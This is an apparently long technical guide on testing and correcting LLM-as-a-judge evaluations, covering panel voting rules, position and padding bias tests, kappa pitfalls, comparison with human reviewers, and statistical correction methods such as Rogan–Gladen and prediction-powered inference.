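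The item-by-item counts also show the effect of a single-veto rule, which rejects an item if any judge does. About 58% of the valid feedback and 26% of the invalid feedback passed all 14 judges. In a batch of 1,000 items with 75 invalid ones, a single-veto rule would catch about 55 invalid items but could reject almost 390 valid ones. The four-veto rule would catch about 23 invalid items and reject about 42 valid ones. No voting rule would catch the 20 or so invalid items that every judge passed.

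Missing verdicts affected the majority rule much more than the four-veto rule. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or did not match the feedback they were supposed to assess. The majority rule required eight votes of "valid", so a missing verdict counted against the item. Its largest error fell from 14.8 points to 4.8 after the researchers repaired most of the missing verdicts. The four-veto rule counted only explicit objections, so the repair hardly affected it. With a fail-fast rule, it is also best to decide in advance whether an unreadable verdict counts as a veto.

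The threshold of four is specific to these judges and this task, and the researchers needed human labels to find it. They got better estimates by using the labels to model each judge's two error rates directly. When they had labels for five of the six models, their estimate for the sixth was off by at most 1.2 points.

A panel of three has fewer rules to choose from, since it can require only one, two or three objections to reject an item. Rejecting on a single objection may be the best automatic rule if the judges are lenient, but it may discard much of the good work if they are strict. If few enough items receive exactly one objection, a person can decide those instead. Publishing every judge's verdict on every criterion lets readers recalculate the pass rate under a different rule.

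## Testing a judge against itself and against people

Publishing every judge's votes makes a panel easier to check, but it doesn't show whether the judges grade well. An evaluator can find some faults without human labels by giving a judge the same work again with a change that should not affect the verdict.

- **Repeat test:** Send the same prompt several times and count how often the verdict changes.
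- **Swap test:** Show two answers in one order and then in the other. The same answer should win both times.
- **Padding test:** Add words that contribute nothing to an answer and see whether its grade improves.

A judge can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. For example, a pointwise judge that fails every item, whatever its content, will pass the repeat and padding tests.

### Repeating the run and swapping the order

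Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. The benchmarks were MT-Bench, JudgeBench (350 pairs of answers labelled for correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer).

For the repeat test, 17 of the judges graded the same pairs three to five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and turned off caching, because a stored reply would make a judge look more consistent than it is. They cite earlier research in which judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. A repeat test should therefore use the same settings as the real evaluation.

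The table shows six of the judges. The repeat score is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two sets of labels. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Position bias is how far one position's share of wins is from one half.

| Judge | Repeat score, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
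| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B had the best repeat score of all the judges and also the worst position bias. A judge that always prefers the same position can score well on the repeat test because it makes the same choice on every run. An evaluator who ran only that test would have picked Qwen as the most reliable judge.

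MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict after a swap almost as often as Qwen did, but it had little position bias. This can happen when the changes favor each position about equally often. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and changes its verdict on 20 of them. If it chose the first position both times in all 20 pairs, the first position wins 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%, and the position bias is 0.10. If it chose the first position both times in 10 of those pairs and the second position both times in the other 10, the bias is zero. MiniMax also had the lowest repeat score, so some of its changes were probably random rather than caused by the swap.

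In this example, the position bias can't be more than half the share of changed verdicts. Qwen's published bias of 0.192 is above that limit, so the two columns were probably computed from different sets of verdicts or with different rules for ties. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and Qwen's was the highest of the 17 judges on MT-Bench.

Swapping the order of the two answers usually matters more when the task is hard. On average, it changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly steadier on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the models might do better with full reasoning.

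Zheng and colleagues ran an early swap test in 2023 with pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, so it had often chosen an answer because it was labeled "Assistant A". Some inconsistency is reasonable in this test because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

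One remedy is to ask the judge in both orders, declare a winner only if the same answer wins twice, and count every other pair as a tie. This removes the advantage of position, but with Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, the swap alone would turn more than a third of the comparisons into ties.

A judge that grades one item at a time has no pair to swap, but its prompt may contain other things in an arbitrary order. In the trick-question study, for example, an evaluator could shuffle the list of known test items or the four criteria and check whether the verdicts change.

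### Two ways to measure the effect of length

Norman and colleagues also measured whether judges prefer longer answers. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests almost no effect, although they warn that they used only one pairwise rubric.

Yang and colleagues, who ran the repeated-vote experiments on LLMBar, found a larger effect when they added a fixed, harmless string of padding. They report a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. They don't define the measure, but it is most likely the share of verdicts that the padding changed.

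MiniMax M2.7 took part in both studies. Its length correlation was 0.0004, while the padding effect for its family was about 0.13. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things:

- **Correlation** uses answers as the models wrote them, so length is mixed up with quality. If the longer answers in a benchmark are slightly worse on average, a judge's preference for length can cancel out its preference for quality and leave a correlation near zero.
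- **Padding** changes the length of an answer while its useful content stays the same. If the verdict changes more often than it does on a plain repeat, the added words are the likely cause.

The datasets also differ, and a judge may be easier to sway on LLMBar's tricky comparisons than on MT-Bench. The padding test is more informative for an evaluator who wants to know whether a candidate model could gain by writing more.

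The kind of padding also matters. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and placed the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. These judges always declared a tie when the answers were identical.

Padding should not change whether a trick question has one correct answer, but it may reasonably lower the question's grade for clarity. Before running the test, the evaluator should write down which criteria the padding should not affect. The padding must also leave the trap intact. In the rumour question, a sentence about the school's location would be harmless, but "think carefully about the last day" would give the answer away.

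### Labelling a sample

Without an answer key, only a comparison with people's labels can show whether a judge's verdicts are right.

A purely random sample can contain too few of the items that matter most. Suppose a judge passed 100 of 1,000 new questions. A random sample of 100 would contain only about ten of those passes, too few to estimate how often a pass is wrong. A stratified sample draws a set number from each group, such as 50 passes and 50 fails. It can also cover each candidate model and type of task.

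When a sample has equal numbers of a judge's passes and fails but the full batch does not, the results need weighting to estimate agreement across the batch. Suppose the judge passes a tenth of the batch, and people agree with 40 of 50 sampled passes and 48 of 50 sampled fails. Agreement in the sample is 88%, but the estimate for the batch is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 96% = 94.4%.

The labelling can then go as follows:

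1. Two or more people label every item separately. They see neither the judge's verdict nor the name of the candidate model, since either could influence them.
2. The evaluator measures how well the people agree. If they agree poorly, the rubric is probably unclear, and rewriting it comes before testing the judge.
3. The evaluator compares the judge with each person's first labels, using the same statistic.
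4. The people discuss their disagreements and settle on final labels, which the evaluator uses to count the judge's errors.

Using first labels in the third step keeps the comparison fair. The trick-question study didn't do this, so its two kappas aren't comparable.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with people. If they agree on 85 of 100 randomly chosen items, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 percentage points either side of 85%. With 400 items and the same agreement rate, it extends about 3.5 points either side.

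### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They say a judge with 85% agreement on this benchmark has a kappa of only about 0.48.

Correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, because MT-Bench has three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The formula then gives

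(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

The 85% leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues don't say explicitly whether kappa includes those comparisons, but their appendix lists the labels as A, B and Tie, and a chance level of one third makes sense only if ties count. With ties included, a kappa of 0.48 implies a raw agreement of 0.333 + 0.48 × 0.667, or about 65%.

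| Comparisons counted | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without human ties | 85% | about 50% | about 0.70 |
| With ties | about 65% | about 33% | 0.48 |

About 20 points of the 37-point gap therefore come from putting the ties back in, and only about 17 from the correction for chance.

Zheng and colleagues' agreement rates support this reading. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. If chance agreement is one third, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.49 and 0.45. A kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench is therefore about as good as a person's. It is low mainly because people often disagree about which answer is better and whether the difference is large enough to matter.

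On RewardBench, which has no ties, raw agreement and kappa are consistent. GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels on 90.6% of pairs. With chance agreement of one half, that gives a kappa of 0.81, close to the 0.809 that Norman and colleagues report.

Reporting kappa alongside raw agreement is still good practice, but both figures should cover the same items, and the report should state how it treats ties.

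### When one label is rare

Kappa has a weakness of its own, because it depends on how common each label is. Suppose a judge passes 90% of valid items and fails 90% of invalid ones. Its raw agreement with the true labels is 90% however many items are valid, but its kappa isn't constant:

| Share of items that are valid | Share the judge passes | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
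| 10% | 18% | 75.6% | 0.59 |
| 2% | 11.6% | 86.9% | 0.24 |

The judge's accuracy on each kind of item is the same in all three rows, but chance agreement rises as valid items become rarer, so the same number of errors lowers kappa more.

Balanced labels therefore keep chance agreement low. Norman and colleagues are wrong to attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to balanced labels raising chance agreement.

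In the extreme case, every label is the same and kappa is useless. The standard program for running language-model judges on RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always A. If a judge picks A 95% of the time, its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 95%, so its kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues found that every judge had a kappa of zero with this ordering, and that the kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898 after they randomised the order.

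Comparing kappas from different batches is risky because kappa depends on the share of valid items in the batch. If 50% of one candidate model's questions are valid and only 10% of another's are, the same judge may have a much lower kappa on the second batch even though it is equally accurate on both. Publishing the counts of correct and mistaken passes and fails avoids the problem, because readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy from them.

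### High correlation with the wrong grades

For numerical grades, many studies report the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, which doesn't change if the judge adds the same number of points to every score. If the pass mark is 50, a judge that adds 15 points to every essay will pass every essay that deserved 35 to 49.

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 judges first for correlation with human scores and then for agreement with them. Three trained annotators had scored each of 1,994 answers 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those also had a kappa, a measure of agreement, close to or above that among the annotators. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728, compared with 0.801 among the annotators.

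The cut-off between 27 and 36 is rough. Han and colleagues accepted a judge if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average, but they had three annotators and so only three pairs from which to calculate that deviation. With a looser limit of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 judges would have passed.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of German law exams, shows how large an offset can be. The researchers had 12 language models solve legal cases and used GPT-5.4-mini as the main judge. It scored each answer out of 100, with 50 as the pass mark. Three reviewers graded each of 45 sampled answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers also tried five other judges.

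Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the 15 model-written answers in the sample 18.2 points higher on average than the reviewers did. This hardly affected its ranking of the 12 models, which had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the main judge's. But it passed 74% of the models' answers, while GPT-5.4-mini passed 62%. After Nagl and colleagues subtracted the offset from its scores, it passed 46%.

An average error near zero can also be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini scored the 15 answers only 0.5 points below the reviewers on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Gemini's errors had a standard deviation of 8.4 points, the smallest of the six judges. Gemini was too generous by a fairly constant amount, but otherwise it followed the reviewers' grades most closely. Fifteen answers are too few to settle which judge is better, but they show why an evaluator needs both the average error and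 the spread of the errors.

### How well people agree

Knowing how well people agree with each other helps in interpreting a judge's results. Yang and colleagues compared the best judge on each of two datasets with the human level. On PandaLM, a set of paired answers to general instructions, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, below the human level of 0.920. On 200 technical questions from Judge's Verdict, the best judge had a lower kappa, 0.620, but it was above the human level of 0.562.

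A judge can exceed the human level of agreement, although researchers often call that level a ceiling. In the full Judge's Verdict study, four judges agreed with the annotators noticeably more than the annotators agreed with one another. Han and colleagues suggest that these judges may be more reliable than a single person, or that they may ignore subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. Random slips can produce the same pattern, because two people both make them, while a steady judge adds none when it is compared with a person. A judge can therefore exceed the human level without understanding the work better than people do.

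Experts can disagree widely about grades. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Clemens Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a 0-to-18 scale, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average. In the BenGER sample, the three reviewers' grades for an answer spanned an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

Averaging several reviewers' grades gives a more reliable standard than using one reviewer's. In BenGER, the intraclass correlation was 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three. A judge that disagrees with a single reviewer may therefore be right, and disagreement with the average of three is stronger evidence that the judge is wrong.

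In an early comparison with experts, GPT-4 fell short of the human level as a judge. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in its field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
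|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 in the role of an expert and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Choosing randomly between two answers would give about 50%, so even the experts were far from unanimous. The gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert amounted to one question out of 25 in each field, so it could easily be luck.

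The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. The experts objected to answers that could do harm, and one psychologist criticised a reply that suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat detail as clarity, while the experts preferred short answers that a client could follow. The GPT-4 judge that Szymanski and colleagues used is now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models. Reading both sides' explanations is still a good way to find out why a judge and an expert disagree.

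### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to determine whether a judge could take a reviewer's place, a question that comparing two kappas doesn't settle. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as the left-out person does.

Suppose three reviewers give an answer 50, 60 and 66 points, and the judge gives it 58. To compare the judge with the first reviewer, the evaluator checks whose grade is closer to the other two reviewers' grades. The judge's 58 is closer than the first reviewer's 50 to both 60 and 66, so the judge wins on this answer.

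The full test, as Nagl and colleagues applied it, has four steps:

1. For each reviewer, take all the answers that the reviewer graded. Calculate how often the judge was at least as close to the other reviewers as this reviewer was, and how often the reviewer was at least as close as the judge.
2. Subtract the judge's share from the reviewer's share. The judge may be slightly worse and still win, because it is cheaper. For skilled reviewers, the allowance is 0.15, and for experts it is 0.20.
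3. Test whether the difference is significantly below the allowance, with a correction for testing several reviewers.
4. Count the reviewers for whom it is. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The BenGER sample covered 15 legal cases. Each had one answer by a person working alone, one by a person who could use AI, and one by a language model. Nagl and colleagues group the first two as human-written, although the second may have been written with AI help. Five people shared the blind reviews.

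| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 30 human-written answers | 15 model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average size of error, out of 100 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| How often it was at least as close as the left-out reviewer | 62% | 41% |
| Reviewers it won against | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Claude Opus 4.7 also won against three of the five reviewers on the human-written answers. The other four judges each won against at most two. On the model-written answers, none of the six judges won against any reviewer.

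The pass is weak evidence because the sample was small. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 graded items per reviewer, and the BenGER reviewers had between 7 and 21. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4-mini would beat ran from 15% to 95%. When Nagl and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 28 human-written answers that every judge had scored, GPT-5.4-mini's wins rose from three to four. Nagl and colleagues describe the result as promising but not established.

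The failing result is also hard to interpret. Under the test, the judge counts as worse unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes failure more likely. There were only 15 answers with three reviews each, and each reviewer graded just nine answers on average. But GPT-5.4-mini also did worse on the model-written answers by every other measure in the table, which suggests that the sample size isn't the whole explanation.

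This matters because the judge's best validation results come from grading answers written by people, but the benchmark uses it to rank the 12 models, where all the answers are written by models.

If the reviewers grade erratically, the left-out person will often be far from the others, and a mediocre judge can win. A pass means that the judge can replace a reviewer who is as reliable as these, so the evaluator should also report how well the reviewers agreed with each other. The basic version of the test needs at least three people per item. With two, as in the trick-question study, leaving one out makes a single person's labels the standard.

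### Results do not carry over between tasks

A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. In Judge's Verdict, Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa of 54 judges, at 0.813. In Norman and colleagues' study, it came 20th out of 21 on MT-Bench and last on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.271. Judge's Verdict gave its judges a reference answer to compare with. On JudgeBench, a judge often has to work out which answer is correct, which is probably much harder for an older model.

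Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench also distinguishes poorly between judges, because the kappas of all 21 judges were between 0.376 and 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the only judges among the top four on all three benchmarks.

Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one that records preferences and one that records correctness. Those results help the evaluator shortlist judges. To find out whether a judge can grade new trick questions, the evaluator needs a labelled sample of them, written by the same kinds of models as the rest of the batch. The sample should have separate labels for each criterion, because a judge may be good at checking the arithmetic but poor at recognising a copy.

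## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An evaluator who has labelled a sample can also use those labels to correct the judge's pass rate. Even a fairly accurate judge usually gives a biased pass rate, and grading more items doesn't remove the bias.

### Where the bias comes from

A judge's passes include valid items that it rightly passed and invalid items whose faults it missed. If θ is the true share of valid items, the share that the judge passes is

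p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The table applies this to the invented judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%.

| Truly valid | Rightly passed | Mistakenly passed | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 18% | 26.5% |
| 40% | 34% | 12% | 46% |
| 90% | 76.5% | 2% | 78.5% |

The raw rate is too high when the true share of valid items, θ, is below the point where the two kinds of error cancel, and too low when θ is above it. That point is (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates, which here is 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%.

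The raw rates are also too close together. From the top row to the bottom, the true rate rises by 80 points and the pass rate by only 52. The ratio of the two, 0.65, is Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge no better than chance has a J of 0. Each point of real improvement adds only J points to the measured pass rate, so a judge with a low J gives good and bad models similar pass rates.

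### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the first equation for θ gives the true rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the middle row, the formula gives (0.46 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.40, as it should. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model judges and shows how to calculate a confidence interval.

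In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which consists of items that both people and the judge have labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of items that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of invalid and valid items in the calibration set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate, and Lee and colleagues adjust it slightly for small samples. Grading more items with the judge reduces only the first term. Because the variance is divided by J², a J of 0.2 makes the interval five times as wide as the sampling errors alone would.

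Suppose the invented judge passes 46% of 1,000 new items, and the calibration set has 40 valid and 60 invalid items. The corrected rate is 40%, give or take 12.5 points. If those 100 calibration items were a random sample of the new batch, their human labels alone would give a more precise estimate of 40%, give or take 9.6 points, without using the judge's 1,000 verdicts.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even if the judge grades unlimited items. At 90%, the correction helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier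 benchmark. For less accurate judges, the correction is mainly useful when the human labels come from an earlier batch.

### How many labels it takes

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 30% of a very large batch. They say that about 200 calibration items, half of them valid, are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Their formula seems to require more. With 100 valid and 100 invalid items, it gives an interval from 0 to 13%, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 180 of each, so they may have meant 200 of each.

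The interval in this example is also unusually narrow. This judge passes 30% of invalid items, so a pass rate of 30% gives a corrected rate of zero, and the interval is cut off at zero, which removes its lower half. If the judge had passed 50% of the batch, the corrected rate would be 33%, and an interval of the same width would require about 900 labels.

When the judge passes few items and often misses faults, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labeling invalid items is more useful than labeling valid ones. In the 30% example, Lee and colleagues' rule gives a mix of about four invalid items for every valid one. They suggest starting with ten of each to get rough error rates. *Metric Match* (2026) instead uses scores from several other models to choose which items people should label.

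A sample with equal numbers of the judge's passes and fails needs weighting here too. In the earlier example, the judge passed a tenth of the batch, and people found 40 of 50 sampled passes and 2 of 50 sampled fails valid. Without weighting, the sensitivity is 40/42 and the specificity is 48/58, and the estimator gives an impossible rate of −9%. Counting each fail nine times as much as each pass, to match the batch, gives a sensitivity of 69%, a specificity of 98% and a corrected rate of 11.6%.

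Correction may not be worth attempting with very few labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels in its tests because the methods it compared became unstable with fewer.

### What the trick-question pass rate could mean

In the trick-question study, 17.2% of the invented items passed, and the kappa between people and the judges was 0.54. If both figures described the same items, they would be consistent with very different true pass rates.

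| True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw pass rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 17% | 0.54 |
| 17% | 0.62 | 0.92 | 17% | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 17% | 0.54 |

The judges in the first row pass too many bad items, so the models' true rate is lower than the measured rate. In the last row, the true rate is almost twice the measured rate because the judges reject half the good items. Any true rate between about 7% and 36% would fit, since kappa depends on the total amount of disagreement and hardly at all on its direction.

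Errors are plausible in both directions. A fail-fast rule tends to reject good items, which would suggest that the last row applies, but judges that rely on memory to recognise old riddles will miss some, which would suggest the first.

This is only an illustration, because Weatherhead and colleagues calculated the kappa on a mix of invented and found items, including retries, and for categories of fault instead of pass or fail.

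The labels needed for a correction probably exist for about 209 items, a fifth of the 256 first attempts and 788 retries. Publishing how many of these the judges rightly and wrongly passed would allow both error rates to be estimated. Even then, the interval would be wide. If 45 of the 209 were valid and the middle row were right, the true rate for invented items would be 17%, give or take 14 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 128 invented items, so more human labels would not help much.

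### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + (judge's pass rate on the other items − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people label a random 200 of 1,000 items and pass 38% of them. The judge passes 43% of the same 200 and 46% of the other 800. The sample therefore seems to contain a slightly smaller share of good items than the rest, so the estimated pass rate rises by the 3-point difference, from 38% to 41%. If the judge is too lenient by the same amount in both groups, the leniency cancels out.

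This treats a three-point difference in the judge's verdicts as a three-point difference in quality, which trusts a mediocre judge too much. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the invented judge, the best weight would be about 0.5, giving an estimate of 39.5%. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator lacks this protection because it divides by J, which is then close to zero.

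Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that, under their assumptions, no method is more precise than PPI++ for yes/no verdicts in large samples. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times wider than those from PPI++.

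They also tested the methods on 1,401 Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the calibration set was a random 10% of the votes for each pair of models.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers most of the range from 0 to 1 is useless, and PPI++ did not help here either. Each calibration set had 41 to 49 votes, which alone would give an ordinary interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges' scores could add little information to those votes because their estimated J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

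PPI's greater precision depends on a stronger assumption, that the labelled items are a random sample of the batch or at least have a similar share of valid items. Rogan–Gladen allows that share to differ, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and half of the new items are valid but only a quarter of the labelled ones are. The judge passes 60% of the new items and 45% of the labelled ones. PPI gives 25 + (60 − 45) = 40%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

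An evaluator with a fresh random sample should therefore use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is for labels from an older batch, provided there is good reason to think the judge makes the same errors on the new batch.

### Comparing two models

That condition is easy to break when several candidate models share one calibration set. Sharing requires fewer labels, but the judge may miss one model's mistakes more often than another's.

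*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where an answer key gives each model's true accuracy. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
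| Raw pass rates | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan–Gladen, a set for each model | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| PPI++, a set for each model | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

In biology, Gemma was about 5 points better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same error, with an estimate of −0.218.

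The formula shows why the correction made things worse. When both models share the same sensitivity and specificity, the specificity cancels out, and the corrected difference is simply

(p for the first model − p for the second) / J

Unless the judge is worse than chance, shared calibration can therefore only enlarge the raw difference, not reverse its sign, so it can't correct a comparison that has the wrong sign. Fiedler's numbers fit this closely. The judge's J on Qwen's answers was 0.382, and dividing the raw difference of −0.127 by 0.382 gives −0.33, so the shared calibration set evidently came from Qwen's answers.

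Using separate calibration sets removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then covered almost every possible result. PPI++ got the direction of the lead right but overstated its size, and its interval did not contain the true value.

Fiedler proposes checking for two warning signs before trusting a corrected comparison. These are a low J for either model and a difference in J between the models (ΔJ). Both were clear in biology. The judge's J was only 0.094 on Gemma's answers, hardly better than chance, and ΔJ was −0.289, with an interval from −0.456 to −0.125.

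The warning signs were much weaker in mathematics. J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ (−0.253 to 0.016) included zero. Yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was above 0.64 for both models and ΔJ was only −0.030, but the result was still wrong.

One reason is that an interval that includes zero may also include large differences, as Mistral's did. Another is that J adds sensitivity and specificity, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a judge is more lenient with one of two models, so that its sensitivity is 5 points higher for that model and its specificity 5 points lower. J is the same for both models, so ΔJ is zero. But the favoured model's pass rate is 5 points higher at the same true quality, and with a J of 0.5, the shared correction turns that into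 a false lead of 10 points. A bias of that size might not matter if one model were far better, but it decides the result in a near-tie. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the leniency, given enough labels.

Fiedler simulated a true gap of 5 points, with a J of 0.3 for the weaker model, and found that a ΔJ of 0.3 made the shared correction less accurate than no correction. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates, J and ΔJ with intervals, and making a weaker claim when these values look bad, instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another option, a maximum-likelihood method that can let the judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs.

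The same caution applies to the trick-question study. The panel graded items from its own members as well as from unrelated models, and it applied different novelty rules to invented and found items. A single pair of error rates would probably not fit all these cases, so the true gap between the pass rates for invented items (17%) and found items (29%) might be larger or smaller than measured.

### How many human labels a judge can save

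Even the best correction can save only so many labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out the limit for yes/no grading of randomly sampled items. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. This holds even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

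Their main result is that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the candidate succeeds at the task, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge needs at least 500 with one.

This matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. If the candidate is right 90% of the time and the judge 85%, many of their disagreements are the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show that in an extreme case, the judge can reverse the ranking. Suppose several classifiers answer yes/no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. The judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, so the best classifier gets the lowest score.

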